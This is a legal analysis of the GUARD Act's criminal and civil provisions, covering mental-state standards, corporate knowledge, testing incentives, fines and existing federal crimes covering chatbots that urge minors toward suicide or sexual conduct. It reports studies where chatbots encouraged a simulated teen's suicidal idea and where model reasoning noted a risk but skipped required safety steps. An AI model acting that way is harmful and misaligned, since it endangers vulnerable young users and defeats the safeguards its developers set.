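The result closest to the violence offense comes from a study that Zuromski and colleagues review. Researchers posed as a teenage girl who spoke of wanting to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Under the introduced text, that support would probably have counted as encouraging suicide. Under the reported text, a defense lawyer would argue that the chatbot agreed with the girl without asking her to do anything, and did not understand what she meant. The reviewers say no study has examined real conversations between young people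 and chatbots, and a prosecution would need at least one such conversation.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 30 questions about suicide, asked 100 times each, first through the developers' own consumer websites and then through their APIs. The researchers did not pose as teenagers. The models directly answered questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the APIs. A direct answer is not always bad, since advice to call a crisis line can count as one. Still, a company that licenses a model for a companion app cannot assume that the app will be as cautious as the developer's own website.

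OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at about 1.2 million people of all ages each week. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated scoring found the new version 91% compliant with the behavior the company wanted, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The remaining 9% would also include answers that were merely less supportive than the company wanted.

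### Whether an error rate counts as knowledge

Suppose a company knows its chatbot urges suicide on one in every 5,000 minors who raise the subject. The risk to any one child is small, but if the company has a million such conversations a month, its chatbot is practically certain to urge suicide on some minors. Under the Model Penal Code, practical certainty is enough for knowledge of a result. Whether the company knows that its chatbot "solicits" minors depends partly on whether a court considers the risk to each child or the risk across all conversations.

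The company would argue that "solicits" describes what a chatbot usually does, just as we say that a dealer sells reliable cars even if a few were bad. It could add that the committee deleted "poses a risk" from the sexual offense, and that a rate of 1 in 5,000 is only a risk. The second argument seems weak, because the deleted phrase covered chatbots that might do what the offense describes, and this chatbot sometimes does it.

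But if any known error rate counts as knowledge, every large developer that tests its models properly meets that standard, because no model's error rate is zero. OpenAI released the new version of GPT-5 knowing that it would sometimes fail, though less often than the version it replaced. OpenAI's figures do not show that these failures were solicitations of minors, but if they had been, keeping the old version online would have been worse for children and would not have reduced the company's legal risk. Similarly, a firm that digs a long tunnel may be nearly certain that an accident will kill a worker, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing anyone.

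Recklessness, at least as the Model Penal Code defines it, is a better standard than knowledge for chatbots with low error rates. The Code requires a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk, so a jury could consider why the company took the risk and what it did to reduce it. The knowledge standard does not require the risk to be unjustifiable, so a company that knew its chatbot solicited minors could not defend itself by showing that the launch had made children safer overall. The bill does not define "reckless disregard," so a court might not adopt the Code's definition. Still, when error rates are low, I expect judges would be more comfortable with a charge of reckless disregard than with one of knowledge.

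### Whether the company must have noticed the risk

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two legal senses of "reckless" in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner's suit against officials who had failed to protect her from other inmates. In civil law, people are generally reckless if they ignore a serious risk that they knew about or that was so obvious they should have known about it. Criminal law generally requires that they actually knew of the risk.

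The GUARD Act's offenses are crimes, so the criminal sense of "reckless disregard" is the natural one. But the phrase is also common in civil statutes, and Congress has used it in sex-trafficking law, so prosecutors would have some room to argue for the broader sense. The choice matters most for careless companies. Suppose a small startup releases a companion app and nobody there ever thinks about the risk of suicide. The startup is only negligent in the criminal sense, but it may well be reckless in the civil sense, because the danger has been in the news for two years.

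In practice the gap is narrower, because *Farmer* allows a jury to infer that a person knew of a risk from the fact that it was obvious. An executive at a large AI company could not credibly testify that they had never heard that chatbots can mishandle suicidal teenagers. A jury would find it harder to infer that the executive knew of a serious risk that this particular chatbot urged minors to harm themselves, especially if outside tests had mostly found missed warning signs rather than encouragement of self-harm.

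### When different employees know different things

In a large company, the employees who know how the chatbot fails may not know who uses it. A safety tester might know that the chatbot sometimes urges simulated teenagers to harm themselves, while an analyst in another department knows that a million teenagers use the product. The manager who approves the launch might know neither fact. Under the ordinary rule of corporate liability, prosecutors need at least one employee who had the required mental state, and in this example there may be no such employee.

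*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) offers a way around this. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew other parts, "the bank knows them all." The federal appeals court in Boston approved the instruction and upheld the conviction. Lawyers call this pooling of employees' knowledge the collective knowledge doctrine.

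The doctrine is weaker than that quotation suggests. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) points out that the court also had evidence that a head teller knew about the requirement and deliberately ignored it, so the conviction did not really depend on combining what different employees innocently knew. Courts have since generally refused to combine employees' knowledge into a criminal intent that none of them had. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with willful safety violations, the judge let the indictment stand but later told the jury that it had to find that a particular employee had acted willfully.

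The GUARD Act does not require intent, however. Knowledge is enough, and *Bank of New England* allows prosecutors to prove it by combining what different employees knew. The doctrine could therefore matter more here than in the white-collar cases that Nyquist and colleagues mainly discuss. Criminal recklessness requires someone to have seen the risk and gone ahead. If the tester and the analyst never shared what they knew, it might be easier to prove that the company knew than that it was reckless, although knowledge is supposed to be the more serious mental state. A court could avoid that result by following the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which rejected collective knowledge in a 2010 civil fraud case.

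Federal prosecutors may not soon bring cases based on knowledge scattered across an organization. In 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual, and one official specifically discouraged scattered-knowledge cases. A later administration could drop this policy.

A related problem arises when companies store the reasoning that many chatbots write out before they reply. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning of nine chatbots and found that in 6% of cases it mentioned a risk but then skipped or postponed a step that the safety criteria called for. No employee knows what such a log contains until an employee reads it, but a prosecutor would certainly want to show it to a jury.

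### Whether a company is safer if it does not test

Testing gives a company evidence of its chatbot's failures that prosecutors can obtain, and a company that never tests doesn't have this evidence. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that corporations in general are easier to prosecute the more their individual employees know, so the law discourages companies from letting employees learn too much.

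The law treats willful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a patent case, a Hong Kong company had copied a French deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

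Failing to test a chatbot would often not amount to willful blindness. The Court criticized the lower court for accepting "deliberate indifference" to a known risk without requiring any active effort to avoid the truth. A chatbot company would come closer to willful blindness if it canceled a planned test after an early version had urged a simulated teenager to self-harm, or told its testers to stop writing down what they found.

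Prosecutors would rarely need to prove willful blindness under the GUARD Act, because the bill also covers reckless disregard. Anyone who believes that a chatbot very probably solicits minors is already aware of a serious risk, and launching it anyway is likely to be reckless whether or not they tried to avoid confirming it. Not testing helps a company only if nobody there suspected a problem, and that becomes harder to claim with every published test.

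A company would also miss some of its chatbot's failures if it ended each test at the first refusal. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots broke several limits more often when the teenager kept pressing after a refusal. Without the added instruction, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points.

Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticizes the introduced text for lacking a safe harbor, which would protect developers from liability if they document their testing and respond to the risks they find. The reported text also lacks a safe harbor, and it makes one harder to add later because it lets the Attorney General write regulations only for the civil duties, such as age checks. The introduced text allowed any regulations needed to carry out the whole act. The Justice Department could still announce that it would not prosecute companies that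 test and fix their products, but that promise would not bind a later administration.

### An example with 200 failures a month

Suppose a company that is about to launch a general assistant runs 10,000 simulated conversations in which a minor raises suicide. In two of them, the chatbot urges the minor to go through with it. The company expects a million real conversations of this kind each month, so it should expect about 200 failures a month. A million is plausible for a very large service, since Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) reports an estimate of tens of millions of mental health conversations between teenagers and chatbots.

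The figure of 200 is rough. With only two failures in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000, or 24 to 720 failures a month. The number could be even lower if the simulated conversations were harder than real ones. But at the measured rate, a million conversations are effectively certain to include at least one failure.

The table applies the violence offense to three versions of the story.

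| What the company did | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, found the failures and launched anyway | Guilty, perhaps even before launch | Probably guilty once the chatbot has solicited a real minor |
| Tested, fixed the fault and then launched | Probably not guilty for the launch, but literally at risk for the development work | Probably not guilty, unless it learns that the fix failed |
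| Never tested | Depends on what its employees suspected | Depends on what its employees suspected |

The company that launched anyway has the weakest defense. It could argue that two failures in 10,000 do not mean that the chatbot "solicits" minors, but reckless disregard does not require certainty, and the company knew the failure rate. Its best argument is that the launch was justified. If its previous assistant had failed ten times per 10,000, the new one would prevent about 800 failures a month, and a jury might reasonably decide that launching it was not reckless. Without a justification like that, a conviction seems likely.

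Read literally, the introduced text made even the company that fixed the fault guilty, because engineers who repair a chatbot that they know encourages suicide are still developing it. The reported text removes that problem, but the company would still have to show that it had good reason to trust the fix. If it repeats the test and finds no failures in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 per 10,000, or 300 failures a month, which is more than the original estimate. To lower that limit to three failures a month, it would need about a million simulated conversations without a failure. Few prosecutors would call a company reckless for stopping short of that, but it should keep watching for failures after launch.

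The company that never tested its chatbot is the hardest to judge. If it licensed a model from a reputable developer and its employees honestly thought the model was safe, it was careless but probably not criminal. If an engineer had warned that the chatbot might urge teenagers to harm themselves and a manager had decided not to look into it, the manager was probably reckless. In either case, with about 200 failures a month, parents would probably start to complain, and keeping the chatbot online after reading their complaints could be an offense even if launching it was not.

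The two versions differ much more if the failures are sexual. Under the introduced text, knowing that the chatbot "poses a risk" was enough, so all three companies could have been guilty, including the one that fixed the fault and the one that never tested. Under the reported text, the company that fixed the fault is probably safe, which is a clear improvement. But the company that never tested can now argue that it did not know what its chatbot was doing, which would have helped it little under the introduced text.

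## The $250,000 fine and the separate civil penalties

Suppose a jury convicts the company that found two failures in testing, launched its assistant anyway and now has about 200 failures a month. Nobody would go to prison, because neither offense carries a prison term. The maximum fine for the first month would be $250,000 if offering the chatbot is a single offense, or about $50 million if each failed conversation is a separate offense.

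### An infraction with a felony-sized fine

Title 18 of the U.S. Code classifies crimes by the longest prison term they carry. A crime that carries no prison term is an infraction, the lowest of nine classes, so both GUARD Act offenses would be infractions. A judge could not jail someone for either offense, even though another section of the Code lists a term of up to five days for infractions. Section 3559(b) of Title 18 limits the term to whatever the law describing the offense authorizes, and the GUARD Act authorizes none.

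The bill's $250,000 fine is typical of much more serious crimes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*, the default maximum for an infraction is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organization. For a felony, the default maximum is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization.

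Because the offense is an infraction, prosecutors could bring the charge without a grand jury. The federal sentencing guidelines do not cover infractions, so a judge would have little guidance in choosing a fine between zero and $250,000. The judge could also put the company on probation for up to a year, compared with up to five years for a misdemeanor or felony. During that time the judge could presumably require the company to test and repair the chatbot, which might do more for children than the fine.

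Defendants could conceivably still face prison under the general conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. 371, which allows up to five years for people who agree to commit a federal offense and take a step toward it. The statute lowers that maximum if the planned crime is only a misdemeanor, but read literally, this exception doesn't cover infractions. Two executives who agreed to keep a dangerous chatbot online could then face prison for the agreement but not for the crime itself. A court would probably reject this strange result, but the bill's drafters could have ruled it out.

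A judge could also fine an individual, such as a product manager. Under 18 U.S.C. 3572(f), the employer may not pay that fine unless the court finds that state law expressly permits it. Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, permits it for people who acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. A manager who knew that the chatbot was soliciting children would struggle to meet that test.

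### When a fine could exceed $250,000

The general statute on fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, can raise the maximum fine above the amount set in the law that creates a crime. The maximum is the greatest of several amounts, including the one in that law, the default for the class of crime, and twice the money that anyone gained or lost through the offense. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) applies this rule to people who fail to file tax returns. The tax statute sets a maximum of $25,000 for an individual, but a court can impose $100,000, the default for that class of crime. Congress can keep a lower maximum only by exempting the crime from section 3571 by specific reference, and the GUARD Act contains no such reference.

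The default maximum fine for an infraction is far below $250,000, so only the rule on gain and loss could raise the maximum here. It would do so if the gain or loss exceeded $125,000.

A company's gain from the offense is hard to measure. If the 200 minors each pay $20 a month, they bring in $4,000 in a month, and twice that is much less than $250,000. But the offense is making the chatbot publicly available, so a prosecutor could argue that all of the chatbot's revenue came from the offense. For a popular assistant, twice the gross revenue could be billions of dollars. A court would probably want a closer connection between the money and the crime, since nearly all of the revenue came from people the chatbot never harmed.

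Losses are easier to identify, because a family may have paid for a hospital stay, months of residential treatment or a funeral. But the loss has to result from the offense, so prosecutors who relied on it would have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which they could otherwise avoid having to prove.

A jury would have to find the amount of the gain or loss, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that the right to a jury trial extends to facts that raise the maximum fine. In that case, a jury had convicted a natural gas company of storing liquid mercury without a permit, a crime with a maximum fine of $50,000 for each day of violation. The probation office counted 762 days, which made the maximum $38.1 million, and the judge imposed a $6 million fine and a $12 million community service obligation. The company objected that the jury had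 necessarily found only one day of violation. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the trial judge decided that community service worth no more than $500,000 would be appropriate, according to ELR's *United States v. Southern Union Co* (2013).

*Imposition of criminal fine implicates Sixth Amendment right to jury trial* (Mandiberg, 2012) indicates that the rule has an exception for petty fines. Even the largest company would probably get a jury, because an infraction counts as a "petty offense" under federal law only if the maximum fine for an organization is $10,000 or less. The government might still argue that $250,000 is petty for a company with billions in revenue. This argument has some support, since the Supreme Court held in 1975 that a $10,000 fine did not entitle a union with about 13,000 members to a jury.

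The judge still chooses the amount of the fine. Among other factors, judges must consider the defendant's resources and, if the defendant is an organization, its size, whether it disciplined the people responsible and whether it can pass the cost on to customers. Judges can also order the defendant to pay victims for their losses, which is called restitution, and must keep the fine low enough that the defendant can still pay that restitution. The fine would go into the Crime Victims Fund, which supports services and compensation for crime victims generally. Civil penalties go to the Treasury, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *S. 3023, as passed by the Senate* (2026), an estimate for a different bill.

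### What counts as one offense

The bill does not define "per offense". The crime is making a chatbot publicly available, which a company arguably does once, however many children use it. The text also mostly refers to "minors" in the plural, which fits a single offense with many victims. But the clause on sexual images covers giving material to "a minor", so a prosecutor could argue that there is a separate offense for each child who receives it.

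The rule of lenity, which favors the defendant, also applies to counting offenses. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955). Bell had transported two women in the same vehicle on the same trip, in violation of the Mann Act, which prohibited transporting "any woman or girl" across state lines for prostitution. The trial judge treated this as two crimes and imposed consecutive prison terms of two and a half years each. The Supreme Court thought both ways of counting were reasonable, so it chose the lenient one, a single offense. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that when Congress has not been clear, courts should resolve doubt "against turning a single transaction into multiple offenses".

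Justice Sherman Minton dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought Congress meant to protect each woman, and surely did not mean to make things easier for a man who transported women "by the bus load". That objection is even stronger for a chatbot, which can talk to thousands of children at once. But the GUARD Act's wording is worse for prosecutors than that of the Mann Act, the statute in *Bell*, which at least referred to its victims in the singular. The word "any" does not help prosecutors much either. In an opinion available on FindLaw, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, attributes the uncertainty in some similar statutes to that word.

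The best precedent for a chatbot company may be *United States v. Reedy* (2002), a case about websites with sexual images of children. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that the statute did not settle how to count offenses and ordered the trial court to resentence the defendants by the number of websites instead of the number of images. A chatbot is more like a website than a single image. The bill defines a chatbot as a "service or software application", so a role-play app with a million characters is probably still one chatbot.

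Even a lenient court might find more than one offense. In *United States v. Universal C. I. T. Credit Corporation* (1952), prosecutors charged a finance company with 32 counts of breaking wage, overtime and record-keeping rules. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order reducing these to three, one for each provision, because the law punished a course of conduct and not every breach affecting an employee. But the Court also thought a separate management decision could be a separate offense. If a chatbot company launched its assistant in March, decided in June to keep it online despite complaints and released a new version with the same fault in September, prosecutors could plausibly charge three offenses, for a maximum fine of $750,000.

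Counting each conversation would also be harder. The 200 failures a month are an estimate from tests, and prosecutors would have to prove that each count involved a real minor. They might find ten such conversations, which would make the maximum fine $2.5 million. Courts would most likely count chatbots, or decisions about chatbots, and the $50 million figure would remain theoretical. Congress could settle the question by adding "for each minor", as the mercury law set its fine for each day.

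The count affects large and small companies differently. The table compares a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a realistic figure for the largest AI companies in late 2026, with a hypothetical companion app that has annual revenue of $2 million. In this example, both chatbots fail in two of every 10,000 conversations in which a minor raises suicide. The developer's chatbot has a million of these conversations a month, and the app has 5,000.

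| | Large developer | Small companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 2,400 | 12 |
| Maximum fine if offering the chatbot is one offense | $250,000, or 0.0005% of annual revenue | $250,000, or 12.5% of annual revenue |
| Maximum fine if each failure is an offense | $600 million, or 1.2% of annual revenue | $3 million, or 150% of annual revenue |

The developer would earn $250,000 in less than three minutes and $50 million in about nine hours. The app would need six and a half weeks to earn $250,000 and 25 years to earn $50 million, although it would need far more users to have 200 failures in a month.

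### The civil half of the bill

The bill also has civil penalties of up to $250,000, which are easy to confuse with the criminal fines. In the U.S. Senate's reported text, the civil penalties apply only to violations of sections 5 and 6 and of regulations under those sections. The two crimes are in section 4, so the government could not collect a civil penalty for them.

Most of section 5 concerns AI companions. On the day the law took effect, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user passed an age check. It would also have to check new users and repeat the checks periodically. It could hire another firm to run the checks but would remain responsible for the result. The company would have to encrypt the data from these checks, delete it when it was no longer reasonably necessary, and never sell or share it.

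The disclosure rules in section 5 cover every chatbot offered to end consumers. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human and that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would have to repeat the notice about services at reasonably regular intervals, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional.

Section 6, which bans AI companions for minors, applies if the age check "determines that an individual is a minor". A company whose check mistook a 15-year-old for an adult would therefore not violate section 6, although it might violate section 5 if the check was inadequate.

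Neither section requires any mental state, so a court would probably treat both as strict liability. A company could therefore owe a civil penalty if its chatbot told one adult in a million that it was a licensed therapist, even if the company had no way of knowing. Oddly, if the same chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, the company would owe nothing under the bill unless it had known about the problem or recklessly disregarded it, as the crimes require.

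The disclosure rules are also drafted a little strangely. They impose duties on the chatbot itself, but the penalties apply to any "person" who violates section 5, and a chatbot is not a person. The section's heading, "Covered entity obligations", suggests that the company is responsible, and a court would almost certainly agree.

Under section 7, the U.S. Attorney General could sue for civil penalties, restitution and an injunction. State attorneys general could seek only an injunction. Techdirt's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain*, a repost of an Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) article, doesn't make this distinction clear when it describes fines of up to $250,000 "enforced by both federal and state officials". Families would have no right to sue, but some might receive restitution if the U.S. Attorney General won it for them.

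The committee also limited states to suing over violations of sections 5 and 6. The introduced text had let them seek an injunction against any violation of the Act, which arguably included the crimes. The Attorney General's civil suits have the same limit. If the Justice Department learned that a general assistant was urging children to harm themselves, the bill would not let it sue over that conduct to take the assistant offline. It would have to prosecute, find a violation of the disclosure rules or rely on another law.

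How to count civil violations is no clearer than how to count criminal offenses. Section 7 provides that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation", which is circular. The duty to disclose arises at the start of each conversation, so a natural reading counts each conversation without a notice as one violation. A company that left the notice out of a million conversations would then face a theoretical maximum of $250 billion. No judge would impose that, and the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would probably forbid it. Still, the maximum for omitting notices could be far higher than the maximum for knowingly offering a chatbot that solicits suicide.

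### Whether the fines would deter

In a brief supporting the gas company in *Southern Union Co. v. United States*, Block and Herman (2012) argued that a corporation's fine "is the penalty", not just part of it, because a corporation cannot go to prison. If so, the size of the fine matters a great deal, and $250,000 looks too small for a large AI company.

Suppose that fixing a fault before launch would cost the company $20 million in delayed revenue, and that launching without the fix carries a 10% chance of conviction. With a maximum fine of $250,000, the expected fine is at most $25,000. With a $50 million fine, it is $5 million, and with a fine of twice the gain, or $40 million, it is $4 million. Both are still well below the $20 million the company gains by skipping the fix. A fine of twice the gain makes a crime unprofitable only if the chance of conviction is above 50%, and the chance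 of convicting a company over its chatbot is probably much lower.

However, a convicted company could also lose customers and government contracts, and a trial could make years of its internal emails public. The fine is also large for an individual, and a manager who must approve a launch may care much more about losing $250,000 personally than about the company losing it. For large companies, most of the deterrence probably comes from the possibility that prosecutors will charge individuals. But prosecutors have limited time, and many will prefer cases that can end in prison to a difficult case about an infraction.

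The EFF argues that small developers may block younger users, disable conversational features or avoid building certain tools because they cannot risk severe penalties under vague standards. The bill's criminal provisions offer some protection against this because they do not criminalize carelessness, set no minimum fine and require the judge to consider the defendant's resources. The EFF's argument is stronger against the civil provisions, which have no mental-state requirement and do not require a court to consider ability to pay. However, a fine does little to deter a company that cannot pay it, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

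A flat maximum is bound to be too low for some companies or too high for others. The European Union's AI Act partly avoids this problem by linking its maximum fines to revenue. For the most serious violations, a large company faces up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, while a small company faces whichever is lower. In the table, 7% of revenue would be $3.5 billion for the larger company and $140,000 for the smaller one.

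## Existing federal crimes of enticing minors and sending them obscene material

Garcia said that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison. A few weeks before she testified, 44 state attorneys general made a similar point in an open letter to AI companies. They wrote that conduct that would be criminal for a human "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine," according to 404 Media. The moral claim is hard to dispute, but it does not describe federal criminal law very well. The federal crimes closest to a sexual conversation with a child require a person with quite specific knowledge or intent, and a chatbot company may not employ such a person.

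The three most relevant crimes are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code: section 2422(b), enticement; section 1470, *Transfer of obscene material to minors* (2021); and section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. The table compares them with the GUARD Act's sexual offense.

| Crime | Act | Mental state | Age limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enticement, 2422(b) | Persuading, inducing, enticing or coercing a minor to engage in prostitution or illegal sexual activity | Knowledge, which courts read as intent to win the minor's assent | Under 18 | 10 years to life in prison |
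| Transfer of obscene material, 1470 | Sending obscene matter to a minor | Knowledge of the material and of the recipient's age | Recipient under 16 | Up to 10 years |
| Obscene depictions, 1466A(a) | Producing, distributing or receiving certain pictures of child sexual abuse | Knowledge | None for the recipient; the child in the picture need not exist | 5 to 20 years for a first offense |
| GUARD Act, sexual offense | Offering the public a chatbot that does certain sexual things with minors | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Under 18 | Fine of up to $250,000 |

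Unlike the GUARD Act, the three existing crimes also cover attempts, and police officers who pose as children online depend on that.

### Enticement and the intent to win a child's assent

The federal crime of enticement requires that the defendant intend to get a minor's assent to sex, whether or not he means to go through with it. The federal appeals court in Boston held this in *United States v. Dwinells* (Selya, 2007). A 40-year-old Massachusetts man had chatted online with three "girls" of 13 and 14, all personas that police detectives and a postal inspector had invented. He repeatedly promised to meet them but never did, and he told the jury that it had all been fantasy. On appeal he argued that the crime requires an intent to actually have sex, and the court rejected that argument.

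A prosecutor would usually be unable to find that intent at a chatbot company. The designers of a companion app may want users to stay longer, and may know that some teenagers will end up in sexual role-play, but neither amounts to wanting a child to agree to illegal sex. The chatbot's messages, however persuasive, cannot substitute for that intent.

The answer changes if someone uses a chatbot to groom minors. In *United States v. Hite* (Wilkins, 2014), an anesthesiologist who had never contacted a child discussed his plans with an undercover detective who claimed to have access to a 12-year-old girl and a 3-year-old boy. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a person can commit the crime through an adult intermediary, provided that the messages to the intermediary are meant to influence the child's will. Seven other appeals courts had already rejected the argument that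 the defendant must communicate with the child directly. (The court still ordered a new trial, because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions and excluded a defense expert.) A court is very unlikely to be more lenient because the intermediary was software. A man who instructed a chatbot to talk 13-year-olds into undressing on camera would probably be guilty even if he never read the conversations, but the company whose model he used would not share his intent.

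Judges disagree about how much persuasion the crime involves. Wilkins read the four verbs as covering acts that "seek to transform or overcome the will of a minor." Lynch wrote for the federal appeals court in New York, in *United States v. Muhammad Waqar*, that a jury need not find any such effort. A defense brief, Jones Day's *Zupnik v. United States*, counts four appeals courts, including the one in Washington, that treat the crime as an attempt to obtain the minor's assent. The disagreement could matter for role-play that a teenager starts, since a chatbot that only goes along with a 16-year-old's suggestion has arguably not overcome the minor's will. But the issue would come up only after the prosecutor had found a person with the necessary intent.

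The prosecutor would also have to identify sexual activity "for which any person can be charged with a criminal offense", as the statute requires. State law usually determines whether the activity is a crime. In many states the age of consent is 16, so persuading a 17-year-old to have sex may not be enticement even though the statute protects everyone under 18.

For years courts also disagreed about whether "sexual activity" requires physical contact between two people. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held in 2011 that it does. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Dominguez* (2021), a case about a man who had sent a nine-year-old a photo of his penis and asked her for naked pictures. The court still set aside his sentence because the trial judge had not decided whether anyone could be charged with a crime for that activity.

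A contact requirement would have excluded most of what a chatbot can ask for, because a chatbot has no body. Congress has since removed it, and under the definition in 18 U.S.C. § 2427 the activity now "does not require interpersonal physical contact". A Ninth Circuit commentary for trial judges, revised in June 2026, still reports the disagreement over contact. The same definition includes the production of child pornography, so persuading a minor to take sexual photographs of herself can be enticement. This partly makes up for the clause on soliciting images that the committee dropped from the GUARD Act, but the prosecutor would again have to prove that a person intended the persuasion.

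### What the company knew about one child

Section 1470 looks like a better fit for chatbots because the crime is sending the material, and the defendant doesn't have to want the child to do anything. The difficulty is proving what the defendant knew. The Ninth Circuit's *Transfer of Obscene Material to a Minor*, a model jury instruction updated in August 2026, requires proof that the defendant knew the recipient was under 16 and, at the time of the transfer, knew the content, character and nature of the material.

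A lawsuit filed in Virginia shows how demanding this requirement is. A family alleges that a Character.AI chatbot engaged in sexual conversations with an 11-year-old and encouraged them (Mealey's, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child*, 2025). The company's computers sent the chatbot's messages, so a prosecutor could easily prove the transfer. But if no employee read the conversation, no employee knew what the chatbot had written or that this user was 11. Pooling employees' knowledge, as the court allowed in *Bank of New England*, would not help, because none of them knew any part of it.

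Under the GUARD Act, it could be enough that the company was practically certain some children were receiving such messages. Section 1470 requires knowledge that "such other individual" is under 16, which most naturally means that the defendant must know that a particular person is under 16.

The case against the company is stronger if an employee has read the conversation. Suppose the company's software flags a conversation, and a moderator reads it, sees that the user is in fifth grade and does nothing. The chatbot then continues the sexual scene. A prosecutor could argue that the company knowingly sent everything that followed. The defense would answer that the moderator could not know the content of messages the chatbot had not yet written. A jury might not be persuaded, since the moderator knew what kind of messages they would be. Still, this argument could apply only to conversations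 that someone at the company had seen, which are a tiny share of the total.

Text alone can be obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book can be obscene even without pictures. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, upheld convictions under a related statute for text-only emails.

A defense lawyer could still argue that section 1470 covers obscene "matter" and not obscene language, because section 1468, on cable television, lists the two separately. That argument is weak for typed messages, because section 1468 punishes someone who "utters" obscene language, which suggests speech, and a typed message looks more like matter. The argument is stronger when a chatbot talks to a child aloud.

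### Why much sexual talk is not obscene

The legal meaning of "obscene" is much narrower than the everyday one. It comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), in which a man had mailed unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books. One envelope reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened it with his mother. The Supreme Court used the case to set a test with three parts, and a prosecutor must prove all of them:

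1. The average person, applying the standards of the community today, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, which means a shameful or morbid one.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

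If a chatbot writes a 15-year-old a love scene between two adults that is as explicit as those in supermarket romance novels, the scene is probably not obscene. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that material that arouses only normal sexual desire is not prurient, and few juries today would find such a scene patently offensive. The reader's age does little to change this, because the obscenity test refers to the average person. A separate body of law covers material that is harmful to minors without being obscene, but section 1470 does not use that standard.

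It is also unclear what "the work as a whole" means for a chatbot. A conversation with a companion can run for months and include 20 explicit messages alongside talk of homework, dragons and loneliness. If the work is the whole conversation, it may not appeal mainly to a prurient interest. A prosecutor would want to treat each explicit scene as a separate work. That seems the more sensible reading, since otherwise a sender could avoid the statute by adding small talk.

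The gap is smaller when the child is a character in the scene. If a user says she is 13 and the chatbot describes having sex with her, the text describes the sexual abuse of a child, as the emails in *Whorley* did. A jury is much more likely to find such text prurient and patently offensive than a love scene between adults. The worst conversations with young children would therefore often meet the Miller test, and the main obstacle to a conviction would be the company's lack of knowledge.

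The GUARD Act's phrase "erotically describes" would cover both scenes without requiring proof of obscenity. It would also cover 16- and 17-year-olds, whom section 1470 leaves out. The bill adds the most to federal law in these conversations, but they are also the most likely to raise a First Amendment objection.

Garcia's comparison therefore depends on what the messages said. An adult who tried to get a 14-year-old to agree to sex would face at least ten years in prison. Only writing love scenes with him might not be a federal crime, although a state might have a law against it.

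Some conduct falls outside all of these offenses even when employees approve it in writing. The attorneys general sent their letter after Reuters reported on a leaked Meta policy that had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had removed those passages. People at the company had written the rule, so a prosecutor could easily have found evidence of human knowledge. But romantic talk is usually not obscene, and it is not by itself an attempt to get a child to agree to anything illegal. Much of it would not be a crime under the GUARD Act either.

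### Pictures that a chatbot makes

Section 1466A covers only visual depictions, so a text-only chatbot cannot violate it. It covers computer-generated images, drawings and cartoons. The picture must either be obscene or both show graphic sexual acts and lack serious value. The child in the picture need not exist, so a prosecutor does not have to show that a model's output resembles a real child.

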